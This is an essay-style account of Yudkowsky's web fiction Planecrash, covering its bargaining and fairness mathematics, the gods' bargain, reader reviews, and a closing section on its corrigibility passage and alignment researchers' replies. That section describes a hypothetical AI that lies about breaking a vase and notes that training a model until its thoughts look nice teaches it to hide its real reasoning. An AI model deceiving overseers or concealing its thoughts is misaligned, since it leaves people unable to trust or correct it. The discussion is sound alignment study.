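A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that whoever commits first still has the advantage. For example, a proposer might announce an unalterable offer of $2 before hearing about any rule. The story's answer is to apply the rule anyway, because people who make exceptions for early commitments will meet many of them. This is sound advice for someone whose habits others can observe, but in a single anonymous game it only means refusing $2 three times in eight.

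*Probabilistic Negotiation* is a first-person account of trying the idea at work. The employee told a manager how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating, from 100% for the top rating down to 50% for a performance improvement plan. They received an average rating, which meant a 90% chance of staying, and the roll of a ten-sided die decided that they would stay. The team, which worked on risk analytics, took this well. A commenter warned that in most jobs it would permanently damage trust.

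### What each person adds

All of this assumes the players know what is fair. That is easy when they find money and can split it evenly, but Keltham wants a share of what his knowledge is worth to a whole country. He uses the Shapley value, which gives each party its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

In his lesson, three people hold tokens marked 2, 3 and 5. A group earns the product of its numbers, so all three together earn 30. The holder of the 5 contributes as follows.

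| Order of joining | Group earns before the 5 joins | Group earns after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3, 5, 2 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 6 | 30 | 24 |

The contributions add up to 78, so the holder of the 5 gets a sixth of that, which is 13. The same calculation gives 10 to the holder of the 3 and 7 to the holder of the 2. Ione first answers 15 for the 5 because she has averaged what the groups earn instead of what the token adds. Asmodia corrects her with some relish.

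In another dath ilani puzzle, two children must work together to get 12 jellychips from a machine, and one works harder. The children in the story propose dividing the chips in proportion to effort, which would give 9 and 3 if one child's effort is worth 3 chips and the other's is worth 1. The Shapley value approach first compensates both children for their effort, which takes 4 chips and leaves a surplus of 8. Neither child can produce any of the surplus alone, so each adds nothing when joining first and 8 when joining second, an average of 4. Including the compensation for effort, they get 7 and 5.

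This depends on honest reports. If the harder worker claims a cost of 5, the surplus appears to be 6 and that child receives 8 chips instead of 7. An even split ignores effort and is unfair by a chip here, but nobody can gain by lying about how tired they are. An even split may work better in Golarion, where people lie more.

A reader found a worse problem and wrote it up as a parody of the contract negotiations. Keltham asks for his Shapley share, expecting about half. Lrilatha agrees at once and mentions that a devil has a veto over such projects. The project now needs the consent of Keltham, Cheliax and the devil, so only the last of them to join adds any value. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so Keltham's share falls to a third. Hell has a very large committee in the parody, and with n extra parties whose consent is required, his share falls to 1/(n + 2). Eight devils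 would leave him a tenth.

The arithmetic is right, so the problem is deciding who counts as a separate party. If Hell and Cheliax act together, Keltham could treat them as one party and go back to asking for half. But the formula doesn't show how to distinguish a real partner from one the other side invented for the negotiation.

### Is there only one fair answer?

Keltham offers his class four conditions that any fair formula for dividing a reward should meet. People who contribute identically receive the same, the whole reward is handed out, each person's reward for two games combined is the sum of their rewards for each, and someone who adds nothing gets nothing. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. A student asks what technical definition rules out splitting everything evenly. The last condition does, because an even split would give a share to someone who adds nothing.

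Readers raised the same point with an admiring reviewer, who had written that anyone who departs from the solution will, in some situation, do something obviously dumb. A trader can use the student's fruit rates to take her apples, but can't exploit someone in a comparable way for having a different idea of fairness. The reviewer conceded this and explained that "dumb" had meant breaking conditions that seemed like common sense. The proof shows what follows from the four conditions, but a rational person may still reject one of them.

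One alternative is the ROSE value, which LessWrong contributor Diffractor proposed in September 2022 in the post *Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost*. It came from an attempt to predict how Planecrash would end, and it is meant to stop people from profiting by finding new ways to hurt each other.

Suppose Bob can choose between an action worth $41 to him and $10 to Alice, and another worth $30 to him and $50 to her. All Alice can do is pay him. The second action is worth more in total, $80 rather than $51, so she pays him $11.01 to take it. He ends up with $41.01, a cent more than the first action would have given him, and she keeps $38.99.

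Now suppose Bob has a machine that would cost Alice $1,000 if he used it, at no cost or benefit to him. An older rule, the CoCo value, starts from what Bob would do if he wanted to beat Alice by as much as possible, then splits the gains from cooperating equally. Bob would get $55.50 without the machine and $555.50 with it. Under ROSE, he gets $41 either way, because using the machine would not make him better off.

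When both players have several actions, let M be the best total they could reach together. Let S₁ be the most that player 1 could keep by moving first and paying player 2 just enough to cooperate, and let S₂ be the same for player 2. Player 1 then receives

M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

For Alice this is 40 + (39 − 41)/2 = 39, as before.

Under ROSE, people who have already done their work can get very little for it. A baker with a finished loaf can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, so he gets one cent. To get more, he needs to phone her and agree on a price before he buys the ingredients, while he can still decline to bake. ROSE also fails against some conditional threats, partly because it is difficult to distinguish punishing someone for disobeying from withholding a reward. Diffractor presented ROSE as close to the right answer but was unsure that it was the right one.

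### What counts as a threat

In the story, a threat is a party's commitment to do something it would not otherwise want to do, made to change another party's choice. A party's best alternative is what it would prefer to do if no agreement were reached.

A company might tell a supplier to cut its prices by 5% or lose the contract. If the company has found a cheaper supplier, leaving is its best alternative, and the current supplier is glad of the warning. If the company has no other supplier and is bluffing, the same statement is a threat. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the company would do if the supplier could not hear it. A company with a cheaper source would still leave, while a bluffing company would have no reason to make the demand.

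The same distinction applies to punishments. Exiling a killer protects the people at home even if it deters nobody, while crucifying people who don't pay their taxes achieves nothing unless it frightens others into paying. But not every unwelcome condition is a threat, and somebody who ignored a bank's warning about an unpaid mortgage would lose the house.

The ultimatum rule fits an ordinary game theorist's definition of a threat, because refusing $4 hurts both players and the responder does it only to influence offers. Readers were still arguing about this in July 2026. The best defence is that the responder is not trying to get more than a fair share. That seems right, but identifying a threat then requires an idea of fairness, so the earlier disagreements about fairness apply to threats too.

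### The bargain over Creation

Several gods in Golarion could destroy the world, and the existing order is a compromise under which each of them prefers to leave it standing. The gods do not give in to extortion, since any god who did would soon face more of it, and they can check what someone really wants. But if someone able to destroy the world would truly rather do so than leave it unchanged, the gods have a reason to make a deal with them.

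Some invented figures show why. Suppose Pharasma values the present world at 100, a reformed one at 90 and a destroyed one at 0. Keltham values the present world at 0, a reformed one at 30 and a destroyed one at 10. If they reach no agreement, he will destroy the world, so both gain from reform. Had he valued destruction at −10, he would be bluffing, and she could safely ignore him. His horror of Hell makes him prefer destruction to the present world, and his knowledge of physics, which the gods lack, gives him the weapons.

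The bargain therefore depends on his preference being real. He does not want to kill everyone he has met in Golarion, and planning it hurts him. He could make himself mind less, but Pharasma might then see someone who had altered himself to make his threat work, and treat his new preference as part of the extortion. So he leaves the distress in place, though he does not deliberately dwell on it or stop looking for other plans. After magic makes him much wiser, he finds he can keep the thoughts from hurting for the time being. He plans to think them again in their painful form before his last mortal decision, so that he makes it with the feelings he started with.

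Carissa has no such constraint. She had been picturing her thoughts suspended over a red-hot river so that she could notice which ones pain had affected and rethink them. With her mind enlarged, she decides that grief is a luxury and gently lets it go. Keltham watches and explains why he could not do the same.

The same logic restrains Nethys, Ione's god, who can see other versions of Golarion and has watched this plan play out before. He would like Keltham to win because he prefers the settlement to the present order, but he also prefers the present order to destruction. If Keltham succeeded only because Nethys helped him, the other gods would see Keltham as a pawn and his demands as a threat from Nethys, and would refuse to negotiate.

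Nethys therefore intervenes only in ways that the major gods would approve of afterwards. He limits the damage, nudges Keltham to be friendlier in the final talks, and removes an obstacle only after Keltham has shown that he can overcome it alone. He also knows about the story's readers, whom Glowfic Wiki's notes describe as beings whose attention makes events more real. He arranges for something that will interest them to happen only if events follow one of four scenarios.

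As a god, Keltham announces that destruction is his best alternative to a deal, and the other gods reach an agreement with him. They shut down Hell, stop holding back mortal technology, and agree to some changes that require little of them but make mortal lives better. Keltham then puts himself into a long sleep, hoping to find the world less alien when he wakes.

### West Berlin

In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration warned that it might answer a Soviet seizure of West Berlin with massive nuclear retaliation. The Americans did not want a nuclear war for its own sake, so by the story's definition this was a threat, and the Soviets should have ignored it. Yet dath ilan also approves of commitments that deter aggression. The reviewer could not find mathematics by which the Americans could call their policy deterrence while the Soviets kept to a rule of ignoring threats.

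A defender of the theory replied that nobody needs to label the policy. Each side should only make sure that the other does not gain more than a fair share by pressing its demands. The ultimatum rule already does this, and the defender extends it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Say a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and tossing a coin over who swerves would be worth 2 to each. If my opponent has committed to going straight, I should swerve with a probability p that leaves them expecting less than 2:

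5p − 100(1 − p) < 2, so p < 102/105, or about 97%.

I give way nearly always, and my opponent would still have done better to toss the coin. If the loss from a crash were 10,000 instead, I could give way more than 99.9% of the time. This is far safer than never yielding, but I must still sometimes allow the crash deliberately, and even a small chance of that is hard to accept with nuclear weapons.

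To do the calculation, I also need to know what my opponent stands to gain and what would be fair. The Soviets and Americans disagreed about who had a rightful claim to West Berlin, so each could believe it was enforcing a fair outcome and the other was demanding too much. The defender advises not giving in at all when the opponent's payoffs are completely unknown, which is a frightening rule to apply to a nuclear power.

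It is also unsettled which side gets to be stubborn. A target wants a reputation for never yielding, so that nobody bothers to threaten it, and a threatener wants one for never backing down, so that targets yield. Both have the same reason to ignore what the other does. For example, anybody should get out of the way of a boulder that fell by itself, but the defender would refuse to move for one that somebody rolled downhill to make people move. An aggressor will then try to make its boulders look natural. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way out of this, but that is still a hope.

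The reviewer concedes that the arrangement of gods in Planecrash is quite finely tuned to make functional decision theory and corrigibility important. Writers can hardly avoid building fictional worlds that work the way they think the real one does, so Keltham's success is weak evidence of how his methods would fare elsewhere. His bargain required gods who could look at him and see that he meant it. Eisenhower could not have shown the Soviets his intentions in this way, so they would have had good reason to suspect a bluff.

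## What readers made of it

Yudkowsky announced the story on LessWrong in 2022, when it had passed a million words. He recommended it to people who had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and found its hero too cautious, its lectures too short and its relationships far too healthy. He added that *Planecrash* was even less suitable for children.

Many people struggled with the layout. Some found the forum pages close to unreadable and asked for plain text. Others replied that readers need to know which character each post belongs to, and that removing the pictures would erase posts that consist only of a portrait. Readers wrote programs to turn the threads into e-books, and one offered to update a file daily while the story was still appearing. There is now an e-book, with or without portraits, and a 195-episode audio version that lasts about 150 hours. The Methods of Rationality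 Podcast began a read-along called *It Makes Sense If You Understand Decision Theory*, with a first episode titled "A Whole Heckin' Heap of Exposition".

In 2025 somebody entered a review of Planecrash in a contest for reviews of anything except books, run by Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Going by its headings in the collected entries, *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* (2025), the review treats the story in turn as a Dungeons & Dragons game, a remake of *The Truman Show*, a maths textbook and a love story. The review is not among the finalists or honourable mentions listed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 387* (2025).

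### Too long, or long for a reason

One podcaster, who had spent 16 months on a read-through of the 1.6-million-word web novel *Worth the Candle*, gave up on Planecrash after 200,000 words, about a ninth of the way in. The podcaster didn't mind the mathematics, but said that two novels' worth of text had covered one major plot point and set up the next, which would normally take about 25,000 words. The podcaster blamed the glowfic form, which is a joy to write and makes it very easy to produce words, while readers want every word to be worth reading.

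At that pace, a conventional novelist could tell the whole story in about 225,000 words. Other critics would cut less. One reader, who called it both one of the best and one of the worst books they had ever read, thought a good editor could cut it to a third of its length and lose almost nothing. That would still leave 600,000 words, nearly as many as *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Fans might also disagree about which third to keep.

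Another reader disliked the forum version, tried an e-book, and finished it in about six weeks at three hours a day. They compared it to *Game of Thrones* and would have cut only a couple of side threads. Someone else abandoned Planecrash but went on to read a lot of other glowfic, and suspects they just didn't like these characters enough to spend so long in their heads. That seems a better explanation than the number of words per plot point, because much of Planecrash is people thinking, and a reader who enjoys their company is less impatient for the next event.

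The main defence of the story's length came when LessWrong users were considering the post announcing it for their yearly selection of the best posts. One user, who had read perhaps 15% of the story and kept wanting to read a textbook instead, voted against the post because it contained none of the story's ideas and extracting them would be very hard. Someone replied that the lessons can't be separated from the story, because readers have to watch characters try them, sometimes failing and sometimes succeeding, and have to care how it turns out. They added that people read fiction for hours every week but spend no time practising rationality, so a novel reaches them where a textbook would not.

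This defence works well for the deception. Readers who have followed Keltham through months of misreading smiles have a good sense of why a clean test result can be such weak evidence. The defence is harder to apply to the tangents about statistics, or to the few pages where Yudkowsky continues his Twitter arguments through thinly disguised characters.

Even some admirers disliked the scheming. One, who gave the story a 9 in the same vote, said it had taught them what to ask about an unfamiliar civilisation if you wanted to improve it. But they found it distasteful that every interaction came with an analysis of how to deceive somebody, and they didn't want to learn how. Editing could do little to fix this, since the deception is most of the plot.

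A reader who had played Dungeons & Dragons for 22 years had a different objection. Stories about people trapped in a game's rules are a bit like detective stories, because readers can look for the solution themselves, but only if the writers follow the rules exactly. Planecrash sometimes doesn't, and one of its writers cheerfully admitted to misunderstanding a spell called Message early on and sticking with that version ever since. Other readers liked how literally the story takes its game mechanics, and thought that clear rules made the puzzles fairer.

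### L Rudolf L's review

L Rudolf L, the reviewer who raised the problem of West Berlin, wrote *review planecrash* (2024). LessWrong's editors chose it for a mailing to about 30,000 people, roughly half of whom usually open such messages. One reader called the review by far the best explanation of the story, but would have liked more about the plot.

L Rudolf L, who admits to skimming parts of the text, gives two reasons for reading it. The first is that the characters rarely advance the plot by losing their tempers or running into a dark forest alone. They think hard about what their opponents will do, and the cleverer side tends to win. He also praises the government of Cheliax for this, though other readers disagree. His favourite character by far is Carissa, who "keeps choosing pain over stasis", and he calls her story perhaps the greatest he has read in fiction about grit and growing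 ambition.

blakestacey, posting on another forum, quoted his line about Yudkowsky's intelligent characters and remarked that "intelligent" here was a specialised term for "insufferable". L Rudolf L half concedes the point, at least about Keltham, whom he describes as somewhere between annoying and endearing and prone to "polysyllabic word vomit". Opinions of Carissa vary too. One commenter thought her merely fine and a bit too evil, and preferred any scene in which the gods talked to each other.

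His second reason is that the story gave him an overview of Yudkowsky's philosophy that he had not got even from *The Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. He thinks Yudkowsky repeatedly takes a general problem, lists some common-sense properties that a solution should have, and presents the only solution that has them all, as Keltham does with the Shapley value.

The move works best for probability, where rejecting the solution can cost money. Suppose I am 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. I should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost me $1.20 and pay exactly $1 whatever the weather. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into a sure loss by some set of bets like this.

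The other cases are weaker. In his logic lesson, Keltham favours first-order logic, a standard system in which everything that follows from the premises has a proof. But first-order logic cannot fully capture the ordinary counting numbers, so L Rudolf L regards this example as the least convincing. No single theorem underlies coordination, and he conceded some points about fairness to his commenters.

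The longest part of the review describes how dath ilan governs itself, which L Rudolf L admires although "absolutely none of this is plot-relevant". Every project and every regulation has one person responsible for it. Once a year the population practises overthrowing the government. If a tyranny arose, everyone would wait for a date they could all guess without discussing it, such as a solar eclipse, and then rebel together. A commenter asked why the tyrants wouldn't prepare for the eclipse. Another replied that few oppressive governments have withstood a whole population rising up, and that soldiers often join in, as they did in Russia in February 1917. This depends on everyone taking part, which the annual practice is presumably meant to ensure.

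L Rudolf L calls Yudkowsky the most important philosopher of the century so far. He credits him with fitting other people's results into one large system, since few of the technical inventions are Yudkowsky's own. He also has serious reservations, because Yudkowsky claims something close to mathematical correctness while people still argue about how much the theorems imply, whether the decision theory is complete, and whether the most extreme conclusions about the danger of AI follow. L Rudolf L thinks the predictions are more like those of a worldview than of a tested scientific theory.

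He later reviewed his own review and stood by most of it. By then he had been reading Paul Feyerabend and Isaiah Berlin, philosophers who distrusted single systems, and had become more of a pluralist. He compared Yudkowsky's philosophy to a macroeconomic theory that sometimes makes coherent predictions but will probably need replacing. He also thought many people in AI safety who believe they have moved on from Yudkowsky keep some of his certainty without the coherence that supported it.

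In that reassessment, he set aside everything in Planecrash except Yudkowsky's philosophy, which he said had been his real subject. The original review has one enthusiastic paragraph on lintamande's Carissa and describes Golarion as copied from a role-playing game. Commenters pointed out how much lintamande and other glowfic writers had changed the setting.

This leaves out a lot. Carissa hears dath ilan's values explained at length and still rejects many of them. Readers who come for one man's philosophy will also find a capable person arguing against much of it. They can also learn things from the people of Cheliax, most of whom lintamande wrote, that are in none of the lectures. A commenter gave the example of an AI developer who trains a system until its thoughts look nice, and so teaches it to make its real thoughts harder to read. Cheliax does the same to its subjects by reading their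 minds and punishing what it finds. L Rudolf L agreed that his review had missed this side of the story.

Another reader says that Planecrash and many of lintamande's other stories gave them a much deeper understanding of honour, honesty and trustworthiness. This reader feels better able to explain why, or whether, to follow a moral rule, but couldn't say how much of this came from Planecrash. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that some readers learned what "Law" means from lintamande's characters as well as from Keltham's lessons.

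### A passage that alignment researchers borrowed

One passage by Yudkowsky has circulated separately among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It describes what dath ilan would do if it had to build a powerful artificial mind in a hurry. Dath ilan won't build one as a precaution, reasoning that people who build a bomb have no right to be surprised when it explodes. But it has worked out in advance what would make such a machine corrigible, meaning that its makers could direct, correct or stop it.

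The machine's task should have limits. Somebody who tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, but not when to stop, should expect a flooded workshop, because pouring in more water can always make it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. A 99.9% chance of a full cauldron should count as just as good as a 99.99% chance.

The machine should stop searching once it finds an adequate solution to its task. A very hard search for the best solution tends to produce extreme conditions, which are more likely to break something else.

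It should also have a low impact, which means changing little beyond what the task requires. Low impact is hard to define. A machine that tried to minimize its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway, since a survivor would go on to change other things.

For longer jobs, the makers should divide the work into stages and give each stage to a separate copy of the machine, which considers nothing beyond the end of its stage. A separate program checks whether a proposed solution would have long-term effects. This program is allowed to look further ahead because it can only answer yes or no, and the machine cannot use its answers to improve the plan.

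Finally, the makers must be able to stop the machine and everything it has started. In the story, the people of dath ilan find an ordinary off-switch easy to design, though the passage doesn't explain how. They worry more about a broom that has already enchanted other brooms by the time somebody switches it off, so the machine's plans and inventions need off-switches too.

Before posting the passage, Yudkowsky invited other people to write a better one. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) explains why ("tag" is the glowfic word for a reply). Someone had claimed that many people could have written his recent list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, and others asked why he had never tested this. He didn't much believe in such tests but agreed to try one. His own entry took an afternoon and came to 2,169 words. As far as he knew, he had invented every corrigibility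 principle of this kind except two.

Jan Kulveit wrote a list of 15 principles in about 40 minutes. His suggestions included penalising the machine for every step of reasoning and hiding tripwires in distant parts of the world that it had no reason to disturb. One reply called this the best list so far. Another objected to the third item, a machine whose final goal is to stop existing and which can most easily achieve that by finishing its task, because a powerful machine might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild the machine. Kulveit would happily have agreed that nobody wrote better glowfic about alignment than Yudkowsky, but he did not accept that nobody else could come up with the principles.

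Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought a list was the wrong level of abstraction. He did not see what a designer would do with an entry such as "shuts down when asked", and wanted to know what about a system's training or workings would make it behave that way. He gave the example of a machine that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. It can tell you, tidy up silently, try feebly to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that you never find out. You would rate the first option highly and the next two progressively worse, but you would rate the last one best because you would think nothing had gone wrong.

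Two very different kinds of behaviour therefore get good ratings, and the behaviour between them gets bad ones. Christiano hoped that this gap would make corrigibility a natural category, which a system could learn without a list of its parts. Another commenter doubted that the gap would exist in the real world, where there are many more ways to act and some might lead gradually from honesty to deceit. Christiano admitted that he could not define a space of behaviours in which the two were truly separate, and said that if he could, the problem would probably be solved.

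The two approaches are compatible. One commenter suggested reading the principles as ways to widen Christiano's gap. For instance, an elaborate cover-up usually requires many changes to the world, so it is harder for a machine that has to keep its impact low. Christiano's objection still applies to the principles that nobody knows how to implement, including low impact.

In August 2023 another writer expanded Kulveit's list into a longer explanation and took the framing of an emergency machine directly from the story. Someone else reposted dath ilan's list for alignment researchers after finding it on what they took to be "some sort of fictional role-playing server", and a commenter told them that Yudkowsky was the author. The lessons of Planecrash may generally be hard to separate from the story, but this one evidently made sense to someone unfamiliar with it.
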